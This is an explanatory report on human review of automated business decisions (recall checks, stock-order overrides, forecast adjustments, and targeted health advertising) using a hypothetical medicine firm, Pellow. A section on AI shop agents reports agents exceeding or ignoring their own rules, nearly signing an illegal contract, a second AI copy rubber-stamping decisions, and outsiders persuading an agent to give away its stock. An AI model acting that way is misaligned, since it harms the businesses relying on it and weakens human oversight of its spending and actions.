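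Food manufacturers that must register with the FDA generally need a written recall plan that includes effectiveness checks. The FDA encourages retailers to have a recall plan, but no specific rule requires one from businesses that don't have to register. The shops where most of the ByHeart failures occurred were therefore under less pressure to prepare than the factory.

Checking with every customer can still miss recalled products in shops if those customers are retailers' head offices. A manufacturer could phone four retailers, hear that all four had received the notice, and record a 100% success rate while hundreds of shops still had the product. Under the rules, a recall can extend to shops or to consumers, and the checks have to go as far as the recall does.

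A small sample can also miss shops that are still selling the product. Suppose 400 shops stocked Pellow's batch and 20 of them still have bottles on sale. A random check of 2%, or 8 shops, would find none of the 20 about 66% of the time. A check of 10%, or 40 shops, would find none about 12% of the time. For a medicine that could seriously harm a child, Pellow should contact all 400. It should then visit every shop that didn't reply and a random sample of those that said they had finished, because it can't tell from a confirmation alone whether the bottles are gone.

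### How many recalled products come back

Companies correct a far larger share of recalled products in warehouses and shops than in homes. At a 2017 workshop, the CPSC reported that companies had corrected about 65% of recalled household products overall, by repairing, replacing, refunding or destroying them, but only about 6% of those already in consumers' hands.

If the same share applied to Pellow, parents would return only 420 of the 7,000 bottles in their homes. Not all of the other 6,580 would be a danger, since many parents would have finished the bottle or thrown it away without asking for a refund. A low return rate can therefore mean that parents ignored the notice, never saw it or followed it without telling anyone. To find out which, Pellow could ask retailers to survey a sample of customers who bought the medicine online or with a loyalty card about whether they saw the notice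 and what they did with the bottle.

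## Reviewing automated stock orders

Pellow may go years without a recall, but its software proposes stock orders every day. To judge which orders need changing, the planner has to know how the software uses a forecast to calculate the order quantity.

### How a forecast becomes an order

One of Pellow's small depots sells 1,000 bottles in an average week. Sales vary with a standard deviation of 200, so they fall between 800 and 1,200 in about two weeks out of three. If the depot started each week with 1,000 bottles, it would run out about half the time.

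How often it should run out depends on the profit per bottle sold, p, and the cost of a bottle left over, h. Suppose p is $4 and h is $1. An extra bottle earns $4 if someone buys it and costs $1 if nobody does, so adding it is worthwhile as long as the chance of selling it is above 20%. The depot should therefore hold enough stock to meet all demand in 80% of weeks. This percentage is the critical fractile:

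p / (p + h) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%

The formula balances two mistakes, as C / (C + L) does for recalls. If sales follow a bell curve, the stock that covers 80% of weeks is 0.84 standard deviations above the average:

1,000 + 0.84 × 200 = 1,168 bottles

The depot's target stock level is 1,168 bottles, including 168 bottles of safety stock. An empty depot with none on the way would order all 1,168. A depot with 300 bottles in stock and 200 on the way would order 668.

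Some systems order only when stock falls to a set level, the reorder point. It has to cover expected sales until the delivery arrives, plus safety stock. If delivery takes four weeks, expected sales are 4,000 bottles. The standard deviation is only 400, because weeks with high and low sales partly cancel out, so a reorder point of about 4,340 gives the same 80% chance that stock lasts until the delivery. During an illness peak, however, several weeks of high sales follow one another, and a safety stock of about 340 bottles would be too small.

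The target also changes with h. If leftover bottles expire and each one costs Pellow $6, the critical fractile falls to 40% and the target to about 950, which is less than average sales. If the planner often cuts orders because of the short shelf life, as she did in November, someone should enter a higher h in the software.

### When an error doubles the forecast

Suppose a mistake doubles next week's forecast to 2,000 bottles while real demand stays at 1,000. The target rises to 2,168. The depot has 168 bottles left from last week, so the software orders 2,000 instead of the usual 1,000. A week later, 1,168 bottles remain. If someone has corrected the forecast by then, the target is back to 1,168, so the depot skips an order and the mistake has cost about $1,000.

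If nobody corrects the forecast, the software orders 1,000 bottles the following week, because the 1,168 left in stock plus 1,000 makes the target of 2,168. Only one order looks wrong, since every later order is the normal size, but Pellow pays $1,000 a week to keep stock it doesn't need. The planner should therefore compare the target and the remaining stock with recent sales, as well as checking the order's size.

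| Possible cause | Effect on the order | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotion counted twice** | Too large, because the forecast already included the extra sales and someone added them again | The forecast without the promotion, and any increase that staff entered by hand |
| **One-off spike** | Too large, because the software expects an unusual purchase to recur | How many customers were behind the increase |
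| **Wrong stock record** | Too large if the record omits bottles, too small if it includes stolen, damaged or recalled ones | A count of the shelf, especially if the record shows stock but the tills show no sales |
| **Lost delivery** | Too small, because the software still counts the bottles as on their way | Every delivery that is past its due date |
| **Wrong unit** | Too large or too small, because someone entered cases as bottles or the reverse | The quantity on the last invoice |

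A wrong stock record or a lost delivery doesn't change the forecast, so a planner who checks only the forecast will miss both. When she finds an error, she should correct the data as well as the order, or the software will repeat the mistake the next day.

### Most changes to forecasts achieve little

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts with actual sales at four companies where planners could adjust the software's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse.

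Adjusting forecasts by hand improved accuracy modestly for the effort involved. Fildes and Goodwin (2007) report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that four companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts on average. At the three that were not retailers, the adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. One of these three, a drug company, held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

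Fildes and Goodwin think large changes work better because they take courage. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to explain herself if she is wrong, so she usually has solid information. Planners often seemed to make small changes only to show that they had done their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then get tired and approve the rest with little scrutiny. Pellow could list its most expensive orders first and refuse changes of less than, say, 10%. Telling planners to make their small changes bigger wouldn't help, because they would have no better information to base them on.

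The direction of a change also mattered. At the same three companies, more than a third of upward adjustments went the wrong way, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and sales turn out to be 580. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which planners may pick up from colleagues in sales and marketing. They calculate that banning upward changes and keeping the downward ones would have cut the average error by more than 20 percentage points. They don't recommend a ban, because a promotion can be a good reason to expect higher sales. But a reviewer should ask for better evidence for raising a forecast than for lowering it.

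At the retailer, upward changes appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. The comparison was unfair because staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, not how much customers would buy. In Pellow's depot, a planner doing this would enter 1,168 as the forecast instead of 1,000. If the software then added its own safety stock of 168, the target would be 1,336. Planners should therefore enter only expected sales and leave the safety margin to the formula.

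### What store managers and merchants knew

A manager may change an order because the software leaves out a cost that matters in the store. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) covers 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets of one chain. Managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The automated system left out the work of unpacking deliveries and the extra sales from fuller shelves, and the analysis suggests that managers improved on it by considering both.

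Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock. A company that sees the same override every week can likewise change the system so that nobody has to correct it by hand each time. The study used past orders and had no comparison group of stores that banned overrides, so it is weaker evidence on profit than an experiment would be.

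In an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, merchants who overrode a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*). Their overrides raised profitability for parts whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

This may be because a new part has little sales history for software to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. For an old part, the software has years of data, and the merchant may be reluctant to give up on a former best-seller. Pellow could likewise send orders for new products to a planner and let routine orders for established ones go through without review.

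### Zalando blocked its managers' price changes

The largest experiments on overrides concern prices. Pricing is closely comparable to stock ordering because in both cases a manager changes a number that software has calculated from a demand forecast. Companies have good reason to supervise such software. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention that automated pricing raised the price of a textbook to $23 million, and that thousands of products went on sale for £0.01, which cost many small sellers up to £100,000.

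At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, software sets discounts of up to 70% for each product and country. Category managers can increase a product's discount, but only by setting the same discount for every country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tested what happened when the company secretly blocked these changes. Three of the four authors worked for Zalando.

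The first experiment covered about 32,900 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only the half of the managers' changes that the company's software predicted would do worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. The percentage increase in profit is so large partly because these products earned little to begin with, and one group was losing money.

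A second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every change managers tried to make. Revenue from the products they had tried to change fell by 38%, with no statistically significant effect on profit. Blocking the better half of the changes, as ranked by the software, reduced profit. Zalando would therefore have done better to keep those changes and block only the worst ones.

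Both experiments were short for a fashion business. Higher prices leave more clothes unsold, and a shop may later have to clear them at a deeper discount. Two weeks of profit figures would not include that loss, so the experiments may overstate the benefit of blocking.

Pellow could use a similar filter for stock orders. When the planner changes an order, the software can calculate the expected profit of her version and flag the changes that look worst. It should then prompt her for a reason instead of rejecting the change. The calculation relies on the same data as the original order, so if she corrects for a missing delivery that the data doesn't show, her change will look like a mistake.

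### Why overrides help in some cases and hurt in others

Many of the good overrides draw on information the ordering system lacks. A merchant may know about a new car part, and a fashion buyer may notice a trend before it appears in the sales figures. Bias explains many of the bad overrides. Planners expected too much from promotions, and Huelden and colleagues suggest that Zalando's managers were overconfident and gave too little thought to differences between countries.

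Store managers' incentives can make their changes to automated orders better or worse. A manager who moves a delivery to a quiet day saves labour costs, even if the software doesn't include them in its calculations. But a manager whose bonus depends only on full shelves may order too much, because someone else pays for the waste.

People also don't necessarily override the software when it most needs correcting. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment, store managers followed the software least when it was most precise. They were more likely to accept its recommendations when demand was hard to forecast, which is when their own judgement could have been most useful. They also tended to increase the quantities it recommended.

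A company can learn which overrides to encourage by asking planners for a reason each time and calculating the result later. Suppose the software proposes a stock of 1,168 bottles and the planner raises it to 1,500. If customers buy 1,100, her change costs Pellow $332 for 332 unnecessary bottles. If they want 1,400, her change adds 232 sales worth $928, less $100 for the 100 bottles left over.

Cuts are harder to judge because the tills don't record sales lost to an empty shelf. If she reduces the stock to 900 and it runs out, a simple comparison will make the cut look better than it was. Pellow can reduce this problem by estimating the missing demand from similar depots that didn't run out.

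Few companies keep the records that this requires. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for changes, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

### An inventory game with an AI adviser

Conventional software follows a formula, but a language model can also read a product description, detect a late delivery and explain its recommendation. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how people work with such a model in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*. In a classroom game, 69 participants each managed the stock of three products, with demand taken from real sales data.

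For each product, the game randomly assigned one of three arrangements. In the first, the participant made the final decision with advice from a conventional formula. In the second, the participant made it with advice from both the formula and an AI model. In the third, the AI placed the orders and the participant gave it written guidance every four periods. Baek and colleagues also ran the formula and the AI without a person. The AI could see the formula's recommendation and depart from it.

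| Who placed the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| **A person, with the AI's recommendation** | 0.534 |
| **The AI alone** | 0.482 |
| **A person, with the formula's recommendation** | 0.466 |
| **The AI, with periodic guidance from a person** | 0.464 |
| **The formula alone** | 0.376 |

A score of 1 would mean selling to every customer and never having stock left over, which is practically impossible. People who made the final decision with the AI's advice scored about 10% higher than the best result without such collaboration. Those who gave only periodic guidance did no better than the AI alone. In this game, at least, checking each order helped more than occasionally guiding the AI.

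Participants helped most in situations that would be familiar to a planner. In one game, some deliveries never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as in transit and so ordered too little. The AI sometimes made the same mistake, and participants ordered more than it recommended. In another game, participants ordered fewer blazers than the AI in summer and more as autumn approached.

Baek and colleagues compared people who had the AI's advice with the better of the AI alone or a person without the AI. The average gain was clearly above zero in only one of the three games. They estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the AI than the participant or the AI would have done alone.

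A classroom game is also easier than a planner's job. Participants dealt with one product at a time and had no money at stake, while a real planner may have hundreds of orders waiting. The game showed them the full demand even when they had run out of stock, whereas a shop's tills record only what was sold. Participation was voluntary, and 187 of a possible 207 games produced data. Baek and colleagues add that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance could narrow or reverse the gap between the two arrangements that used an AI.

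They also tested the software without people on 1,320 simulated ordering problems and found a weakness that a reviewer should look for. One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, barely responded to the costs of running out and overstocking. It should have kept much more stock when the critical fractile rose from 50% to 95%, but the share of periods in which it had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%. The formula's share rose from 47% to 60%.

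When deliveries were reliable, it worked best to have the language model estimate demand and the formula calculate the order. But when one delivery in four got lost, results were much better if the model made the final decision. Pellow could use a model for the forecast, keep the arithmetic in ordinary code, and have a person chase missing deliveries.

### Automated buying at Amazon

Like Morrisons, large online retailers place too many orders for anyone to check each one. Each regional centre of the Chinese retailer JD.com manages more than 10 million products, according to *JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025). JD.com's software learns target and safety stock levels directly from forecasts and simulations. People can still set the limits on warehouse space and transport, and investigate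 products with unusual stock patterns.

Amazon went further than most companies in taking routine decisions away from its buyers. In 2018, Bloomberg described an initiative known inside the company as "hands off the wheel", in which software took over much of the forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation. Buyers could override the software at first, but Amazon increasingly discouraged this as the forecasts improved. Alex Kantrowitz reported in Harvard Business Review in 2020 that many of the buyers had moved to other jobs in the company.

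Neither account includes a controlled comparison of profits with and without the buyers' overrides. Amazon's experience therefore shows that a retailer can operate without routine review of orders, but not what Amazon gained or lost by doing so. Amazon can also test and improve its forecasts more easily than a company like Pellow because it has far more sales data.

A smaller company could withdraw review in stages, starting with established products for which a year of records shows that planners' changes lost money. It should continue to review launches, promotions and a random sample of the automated orders.

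### AI agents that ran a shop

AI agents have recently taken on the whole job of a shopkeeper, including choosing suppliers and setting prices. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the AI safety company Andon Labs had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

In the first phase, Claudius ordered more stock when supplies ran low, but it lost money. It quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them, then sold the cubes for less than they cost. Anthropic reports that it also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

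For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed Claudius what it had paid for each item, and instructed it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic considers these compulsory checks among the most effective changes, although it made several improvements at once and can't separate their effects. A person still had to make every purchase because Claudius had no access to a payment system.

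Anthropic also added a second AI agent, acting as chief executive, to approve Claudius's financial decisions. This agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for future delivery, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law prohibits such contracts. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so a company shouldn't count a second copy of the same AI as an independent reviewer.

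Andon Labs then moved on to a real shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna also managed two employees. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna repeatedly ordered too many candles. Its other mistakes included missing price tags and scheduling errors.

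The shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. It was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Rent alone is about $250 a day, so bad buying may explain only part of the loss. Nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

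A Stockholm café run by another Andon Labs agent, Mona, apparently started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes its first two weeks, but that is too short to judge how much food a café wastes or whether it makes a profit.

An agent may not follow its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August 2026, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after people reminded it of the policy it had written. An agent could lose track of a spending limit in the same way. Outsiders can also exploit an agent. Slashdot recounts how Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded the earlier vending agent to give away its entire stock. A supplier might similarly persuade an agent to buy surplus goods.

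### Nike's planning software

In June 2000, Nike began using software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand for its shoes and plan their production. On 26 February 2001, it warned investors that its quarterly profit would be about a third lower than expected. Nike blamed problems with the new system, which had left it with too few of some shoes and too many of others. It estimated the lost sales at up to $100 million.

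CIO magazine reported in 2004 that, besides making bad forecasts, the software had ignored some orders and duplicated others. It also deleted order data six to eight weeks after staff entered them, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make. Even an attentive reviewer could not have spotted a duplicate once the software had deleted the original order. i2 said that Nike had not followed its advice on introducing the software.

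Nike's warning didn't separate the cost of wrong forecasts from the cost of wrong orders, but a better forecast would not have stopped the duplicate orders. Before Pellow replaces its ordering software, it should run the old and new systems side by side for a few months and investigate every large difference. It should also keep its own record of each order it sends, outside the planning software, and compare that record with the factories' records.

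### Zillow's home purchases

Zillow, a US property website, used to buy homes directly from their owners, renovate them and resell them. Its offers depended on forecasts of each home's sale price several months later. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In its results that November, it reduced the value of its homes by $304 million because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to receive. It announced that it would close the home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff.

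Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. The pace of buying made this forecasting failure much more expensive. Zillow bought about three homes for each one it sold, so for most purchases it did not yet have a sale price to compare with the forecast. When it stopped signing new contracts in October, it had already agreed to buy thousands more homes.

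Human decisions may have added to the losses. Investors who sued Zillow alleged that managers had raised offers above the software's figures to buy more homes. If the allegation is correct, people were involved in the pricing, but their changes made the software's error larger. Fildes and Goodwin's planners did something similar on a smaller scale when they raised forecasts that were already too high.

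Checking each home separately would probably not have been enough, because a price that is 5% too high can look reasonable for any single house. Pellow could make the same mistake with medicine. Suppose it had 50 depots like the one that sells 1,000 bottles a week, and every forecast was 5% too high. Each depot would overestimate its weekly sales by 50 bottles, well within the normal variation of 200, so no planner would have reason to object to her own depot's order. Together, the depots would overestimate demand by 2,500 bottles a week. Someone at head office should therefore compare total forecasts with total sales every week, and hold back any increase in orders if the forecasts have been too high for a month.

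## Reviewing alerts that start or steer targeted advertising

Pellow's marketing manager can approve or refuse the campaign that the software proposed in November. But once the campaign starts, software makes millions of smaller decisions about who sees an advertisement and what Pellow pays to show it.

### Where, who and how much

A forecast can control when and where a campaign runs, who sees it, and how much the company bids for each advertisement.

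The trigger rule controls when and where a campaign runs. Pellow's might start a campaign wherever forecast illness is 30% above normal and stop it when the excess falls below 10%. Without a stopping threshold, the campaign could go on for weeks after the children have recovered.

An advertising platform usually has to guess who belongs in a target audience. It rarely has direct data on whether someone has a small child, for example, so it infers this from the pages they read and the things they buy.

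The bid also depends on a forecast of how many extra bottles the advertisement will sell. Suppose one in 500 people who see it will buy a bottle they would not otherwise have bought. At $4 profit a bottle, showing the advertisement 1,000 times is worth $8. If the software estimates twice as many extra sales, it will bid up to $16 and win more auctions, many of them at a loss. Random errors in the estimates don't cancel out, because the software wins most often when it has overestimated a viewer's interest.

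At $8 per thousand, an $80,000 campaign buys 10 million advertisements. Reviewing each one for a second would take about 2,800 hours, and the auction for each one is over in milliseconds. A person therefore has to review the rules before the campaign and a sample of the results afterwards.

| | Before the campaign | After it starts |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Do recent illness estimates match official counts? When will the campaign stop? | Did the chosen areas really have more illness? |
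| **Audience** | Read the name of every category, including those the platform suggests | Who saw the advertisements, by age and area? |
| **Bids and budget** | Set a maximum price and a total budget | Check spending hourly on the first day, then daily |
| **Wording** | Read every version, including any that software wrote | Read complaints and look at some advertisements as people saw them |

The manager should also check that shops have the medicine in stock and that Pellow hasn't put it on hold, to avoid repeating the mistake of discounting recalled infant formula.

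Samples are good at finding common problems. If 2% of the advertisements appeared on unsuitable websites, a random sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time. If only one in 1,000 did, or 10,000 advertisements in all, the sample would miss them all about 82% of the time. To guard against rare but serious mistakes, Pellow needs a list of forbidden sites and audiences from the start.

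### Clorox and the connected thermometers

Clorox, a US company that makes bleach and disinfectant wipes, began by tracking flu through social media. Birkner's *How Clorox Used Social Media to Curb Flu Season* describes an analysis of more than a million tweets with terms such as "flu" and "chicken noodle soup". Online conversations about flu rose a week before the CDC's confirmed cases did, and Clorox planned to use this finding in its marketing for the winter of 2015–16.

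Two years later, Clorox was using data from Kinsa, a start-up whose thermometer connects to a phone app where users can track fevers and symptoms. More than 500,000 American households had one of the thermometers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Businesses are using ‘smart thermometer’ data to target ads to patients*, which summarises a 2018 New York Times report. Kinsa removed identifying details, combined the readings and told Clorox which ZIP codes (US postal areas) had a spike in fevers. Clorox then directed digital advertisements for disinfectants to those areas. Pharmacies and manufacturers used the data to advertise cough and cold products, much as Pellow wants to.

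Kinsa claimed that its data increased people's interaction with Clorox's advertisements by 22% between November 2017 and March 2018, according to WARC, a marketing information company. On a later sales page, Kinsa's *Unique Insights to Curb the Spread of Illness Together*, the company promises 55% more engagement and a 10:1 return on advertising spending. All these figures come from Kinsa, which sells the data.

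People can interact with an advertisement without buying the product, and even sales can overstate the effect of advertising, because people buy more medicine where more of them are ill. In Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing*, a Kinsa executive mentions test and control groups for the cold remedy Mucinex, but describes the comparison as "our audience versus audiences in general". A fairer test would run no advertisements in a randomly chosen half of the flagged areas.

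The fever data may also be sparse in small areas. The United States has roughly 33,000 ZIP codes with residents, so 500,000 households would average about 15 in each, and two families with the same cold could cause a spike. Kinsa may have smoothed its figures to reduce this problem, and it told Digiday that it grouped data into the much larger market areas that advertisers use. Pellow would still need to compare the estimates with official counts, as it would with Google Flu Trends.

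Kinsa's *Privacy Principle* openly lists directing companies' marketing to "sicker areas" alongside helping pharmacies avoid shortages and warning schools about outbreaks. It says that Kinsa doesn't sell individual data and asks users to opt in before they share their location. In written answers to a US Senate committee in *Enlisting Big Data in the Fight Against Coronavirus*, Kinsa's chief executive, Singh (2020), accepted that someone could, with enough effort, re-identify individual records from which a company had removed the names. But he argued that the percentage of people in a county who are ill can't identify anyone.

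That argument is sound for a county, but Clorox used ZIP codes, which are usually much smaller. Dodge (2019), in *Sickweather CEO*, objects that Kinsa publicly named schools it gave thermometers to, and that such a school may be the only one in its ZIP code. Someone could then combine the local fever data with advertising identifiers from phones to guess which families were affected. Dodge ran a rival illness-tracking company, and he doesn't cite a case of this happening. But he describes a useful safeguard at the market research company Nielsen, which withholds an area's sales figures if they would reveal a single store's sales. Pellow could likewise refuse illness data for any area with fewer than, say, 100 reporting households.

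Advertising to a whole ZIP code doesn't reveal who in it is ill, but a parent who clicks on an advertisement for children's cold medicine gives the platform a reason to infer that her child is ill. The marketing manager should find out what the platform records about that click and whether it can use the information for other advertisers.

### What a $24,000 mistake leaves out

Suppose Pellow buys such data and its software flags 40 areas for a campaign that costs $2,000 per area. If 30% of the flags are wrong, Pellow wastes $24,000 advertising in 12 areas without unusual illness.

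The campaign's profit depends more on the other 28 areas. If advertising brings in $3,500 of profit in each, Pellow gains $1,500 per area after costs, or $42,000, and is $18,000 ahead despite the mistakes. But parents of sick children often buy medicine without seeing an advertisement. If half of the $3,500 would have come in anyway, Pellow loses $250 in every correctly flagged area and $31,000 overall. The manager can estimate how much would have come in anyway by leaving a few flagged areas without advertising.

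Checking the 40 areas by hand is also practical. It would take about 13 hours at 20 minutes each, and finding half of the wrong ones would save $12,000.

These sums exclude harm to the people who see the advertisements, and a correct forecast can do more harm than a wrong one. A healthy family loses nothing by seeing an unnecessary advertisement for cold medicine, but a woman who shares a computer with her employer or parents may not want it to show advertisements for a condition she has kept private.

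Advertisers can also exploit distress. Christine Bannan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the New York Times that Kinsa's business raised more of an ethical question, about targeting people who are ill, than a privacy one. In 2021, Clorox ran advertisements on public transport and in airports aimed at a "Mild-to-Moderate Anxiety Prone Audience", according to a case study by OAAA, the US trade association for outdoor advertising. The phrase may mean travellers who worried about infection during the pandemic, and an advertisement for disinfectant could reassure them. It could also make them more anxious and lead them to buy more.

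Pellow's reviewer should read the wording as a tired parent with a feverish child would. "Relieves a blocked nose" helps that parent decide, while "Don't wait until it's too late" is frightening and isn't true of a cold. She should also refuse to raise bids for parents who search for symptoms at three in the morning, even if they are the most likely to buy.

### Target's pregnancy scores

The best-known story about a prediction that was too accurate comes from the US retailer Target. Its statistician Andrew Pole found that purchases of about 25 products, including unscented lotion and certain vitamins, indicated that a customer might be pregnant. Vice's *Target Knows You’re Pregnant* reports that he could also estimate her due date, so Target could time its coupons to the stage of her pregnancy.

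In 2012, the New York Times told the story of an unnamed man who learned of his teenage daughter's pregnancy through offers Target sent her. A Forbes headline then stated as fact that Target had known about the pregnancy before he did. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reproduces an objection from Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to speak at a conference in 2010. Siegel points out that nobody had shown the offers came from the pregnancy scores, and that the daughter could have been in the wrong marketing group by accident. Siegel earns his living from predictive analytics and has a reason to defend it, but he is right that the anecdote is weak evidence.

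The scores themselves were real, and Target mixed baby products with unrelated ones in its mailings. The usual explanation is that Target wanted to hide what it had inferred. Piatetsky quotes another explanation from the statistician Kaiser Fung, that many of the women who received the coupons weren't pregnant.

Fung's explanation is plausible because pregnancy is uncommon among shoppers. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 female customers are pregnant, and a score flags 80% of them and 3% of the others. It flags 1,600 women who are pregnant and 2,940 who aren't, so nearly two-thirds of the flags are wrong. Most of the wrongly flagged women will ignore the coupons, but getting them could be painful for someone who has just had a miscarriage.

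A more accurate score reveals more of customers' secrets, so a reviewer can't protect their privacy by demanding one. The reviewer can instead ask whether the company would be willing to tell customers why they received the offer. If the company would have to disguise the reason, it should let customers volunteer the information, for example by signing up for a baby list.

### The audiences that Facebook sold

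In 2017, Facebook's advertising system offered an audience of 2,274 people under the label "Jew hater". ProPublica's *Facebook Enabled Advertisers to Reach 'Jew Haters'* reports that the group was too small to target alone, so the system suggested adding people interested in the Second Amendment, the US right to bear arms. The reporters instead added Nazi-related categories and a German far-right party, whose 194,600 followers made up about 96% of the combined audience. They paid $30 to promote three posts, and Facebook approved all three within 15 minutes.

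ProPublica attributed the categories to an algorithm that turned users' profile entries into audiences. Facebook said that "there's no algorithm involved" because users had typed the phrases themselves, according to CBS News' *Facebook allowed advertisements to target "Jew haters," report says*. Either way, software made the phrases available to advertisers before anyone at Facebook had read them.

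In a statement reproduced in MarTech's *Facebook will add 'more human review' of ad-targeting options*, Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, promised more human review. She said Facebook had disabled the section of its targeting that contained offensive terms, then reinstated about 5,000 of the most commonly used terms, such as "nurse", after checking them by hand. She explained that the company had missed the offensive terms because people used them so rarely. Reviewing the most popular categories first will therefore leave such terms available to advertisers, unless the company disables every category until someone has reviewed it.

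Human review then failed too. In August 2018, a category for people interested in the "white genocide conspiracy theory" passed Facebook's review, according to Gizmodo Australia. The Intercept, a news site, bought advertising aimed at this category days after a gunman killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue. According to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Allowed Advertisers to Target ‘White Genocide’ Enthusiasts*, a Facebook spokesman said that people ultimately approved any newly added interest. A person had therefore presumably accepted this category.

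The Los Angeles Times article *Facebook decided which users are interested in Nazis* (2019) describes a February 2019 test in which reporters bought access to people interested in Joseph Goebbels, Heinrich Himmler and Josef Mengele. The test revealed a gap between Facebook's review of audience categories and its review of advertisements. Facebook had already blocked obvious words such as "Hitler" and "Nazi", and it admitted that its moderators should have removed the other categories too. But the advertisements contained only the word "test" or the newspaper's logo, so the separate team that checked their content had no reason to object. Pellow's reviewer should see the audience and the advertisement side by side, because a question like "Is your child safe?" means something different to parents whose child has just left hospital than to all parents in a region.

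In April 2020, while Facebook was removing false claims about COVID-19, it let advertisers target more than 78 million people interested in "pseudoscience". The Markup's *Want to Find a Misinformed Public?* (2020) reports that Facebook approved a test advertisement aimed at them. Facebook then deleted the category and paused some others while it evaluated its list, according to The Express Tribune's *Facebook gets rid of 'pseudoscience' ad-targeting category*.

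Outsiders found all four problems by placing small advertisements. A company can test its own reviewers the same way, at little cost. It should also review old categories when events change their meaning, since "pseudoscience" may have seemed harmless before the pandemic.

### GoodRx, BetterHelp and the customer lists

A company can also build an audience from its own customers' data, in which case no platform employee sees a suspicious label. In August 2019, GoodRx, a US company that offers discounts on prescription medicines, made lists of users who had bought particular drugs, including some for heart disease and blood pressure. According to the FTC, it uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook to show them health advertisements, although it had promised to keep such information private.

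In 2023, GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting wrongdoing and accepted a ban on sharing users' health data for advertising. The FTC said the company had no adequate written policy on sharing data until a consumer group exposed the practice in February 2020.

BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had a person deciding what to upload to Facebook. According to the FTC's 2023 complaint, the company gave full discretion over this to a junior marketing analyst, a recent graduate with little training in protecting health data. BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of nearly 2 million current and former clients. It agreed to pay $7.8 million for customer refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

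Tracking pixels sent some of the data in these cases. These are small pieces of code that report a visitor's actions on a website to an advertising company. They send data without anyone uploading it, so a reviewer who checks only customer lists will miss it. If a worried parent opens a page on Pellow's site called "drowsy-after-dose", a pixel may send the page's address to the advertising platform along with an identifier for her phone. Pellow should remove pixels from its safety and complaints pages and have someone with privacy training read what the remaining ones send.

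### What the law forbids

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to most online platforms since February 2024. It bars them from showing advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. It also bars them from showing advertisements based on any profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors. The smallest platforms are exempt.

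A harmless-looking category can reveal sensitive information. After an inquiry from the European Commission, LinkedIn announced in June 2024 that advertisers in the EU could no longer target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, because a group's subject might reveal a member's politics or religion.

The ban on profiling applies to platforms, but advertisers have their own duties under the GDPR, which requires explicit consent for many uses of health data. In October 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine reveals health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else. A list of people who ordered a cold medicine from an online pharmacy could therefore count as health data. Article 22 of the GDPR is less likely to apply, because seeing an advertisement for cold medicine seldom has a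 serious effect.

Advertising to everyone in a region with high levels of illness avoids most of these problems, as long as Pellow doesn't also target people whose browsing suggests their child is ill.

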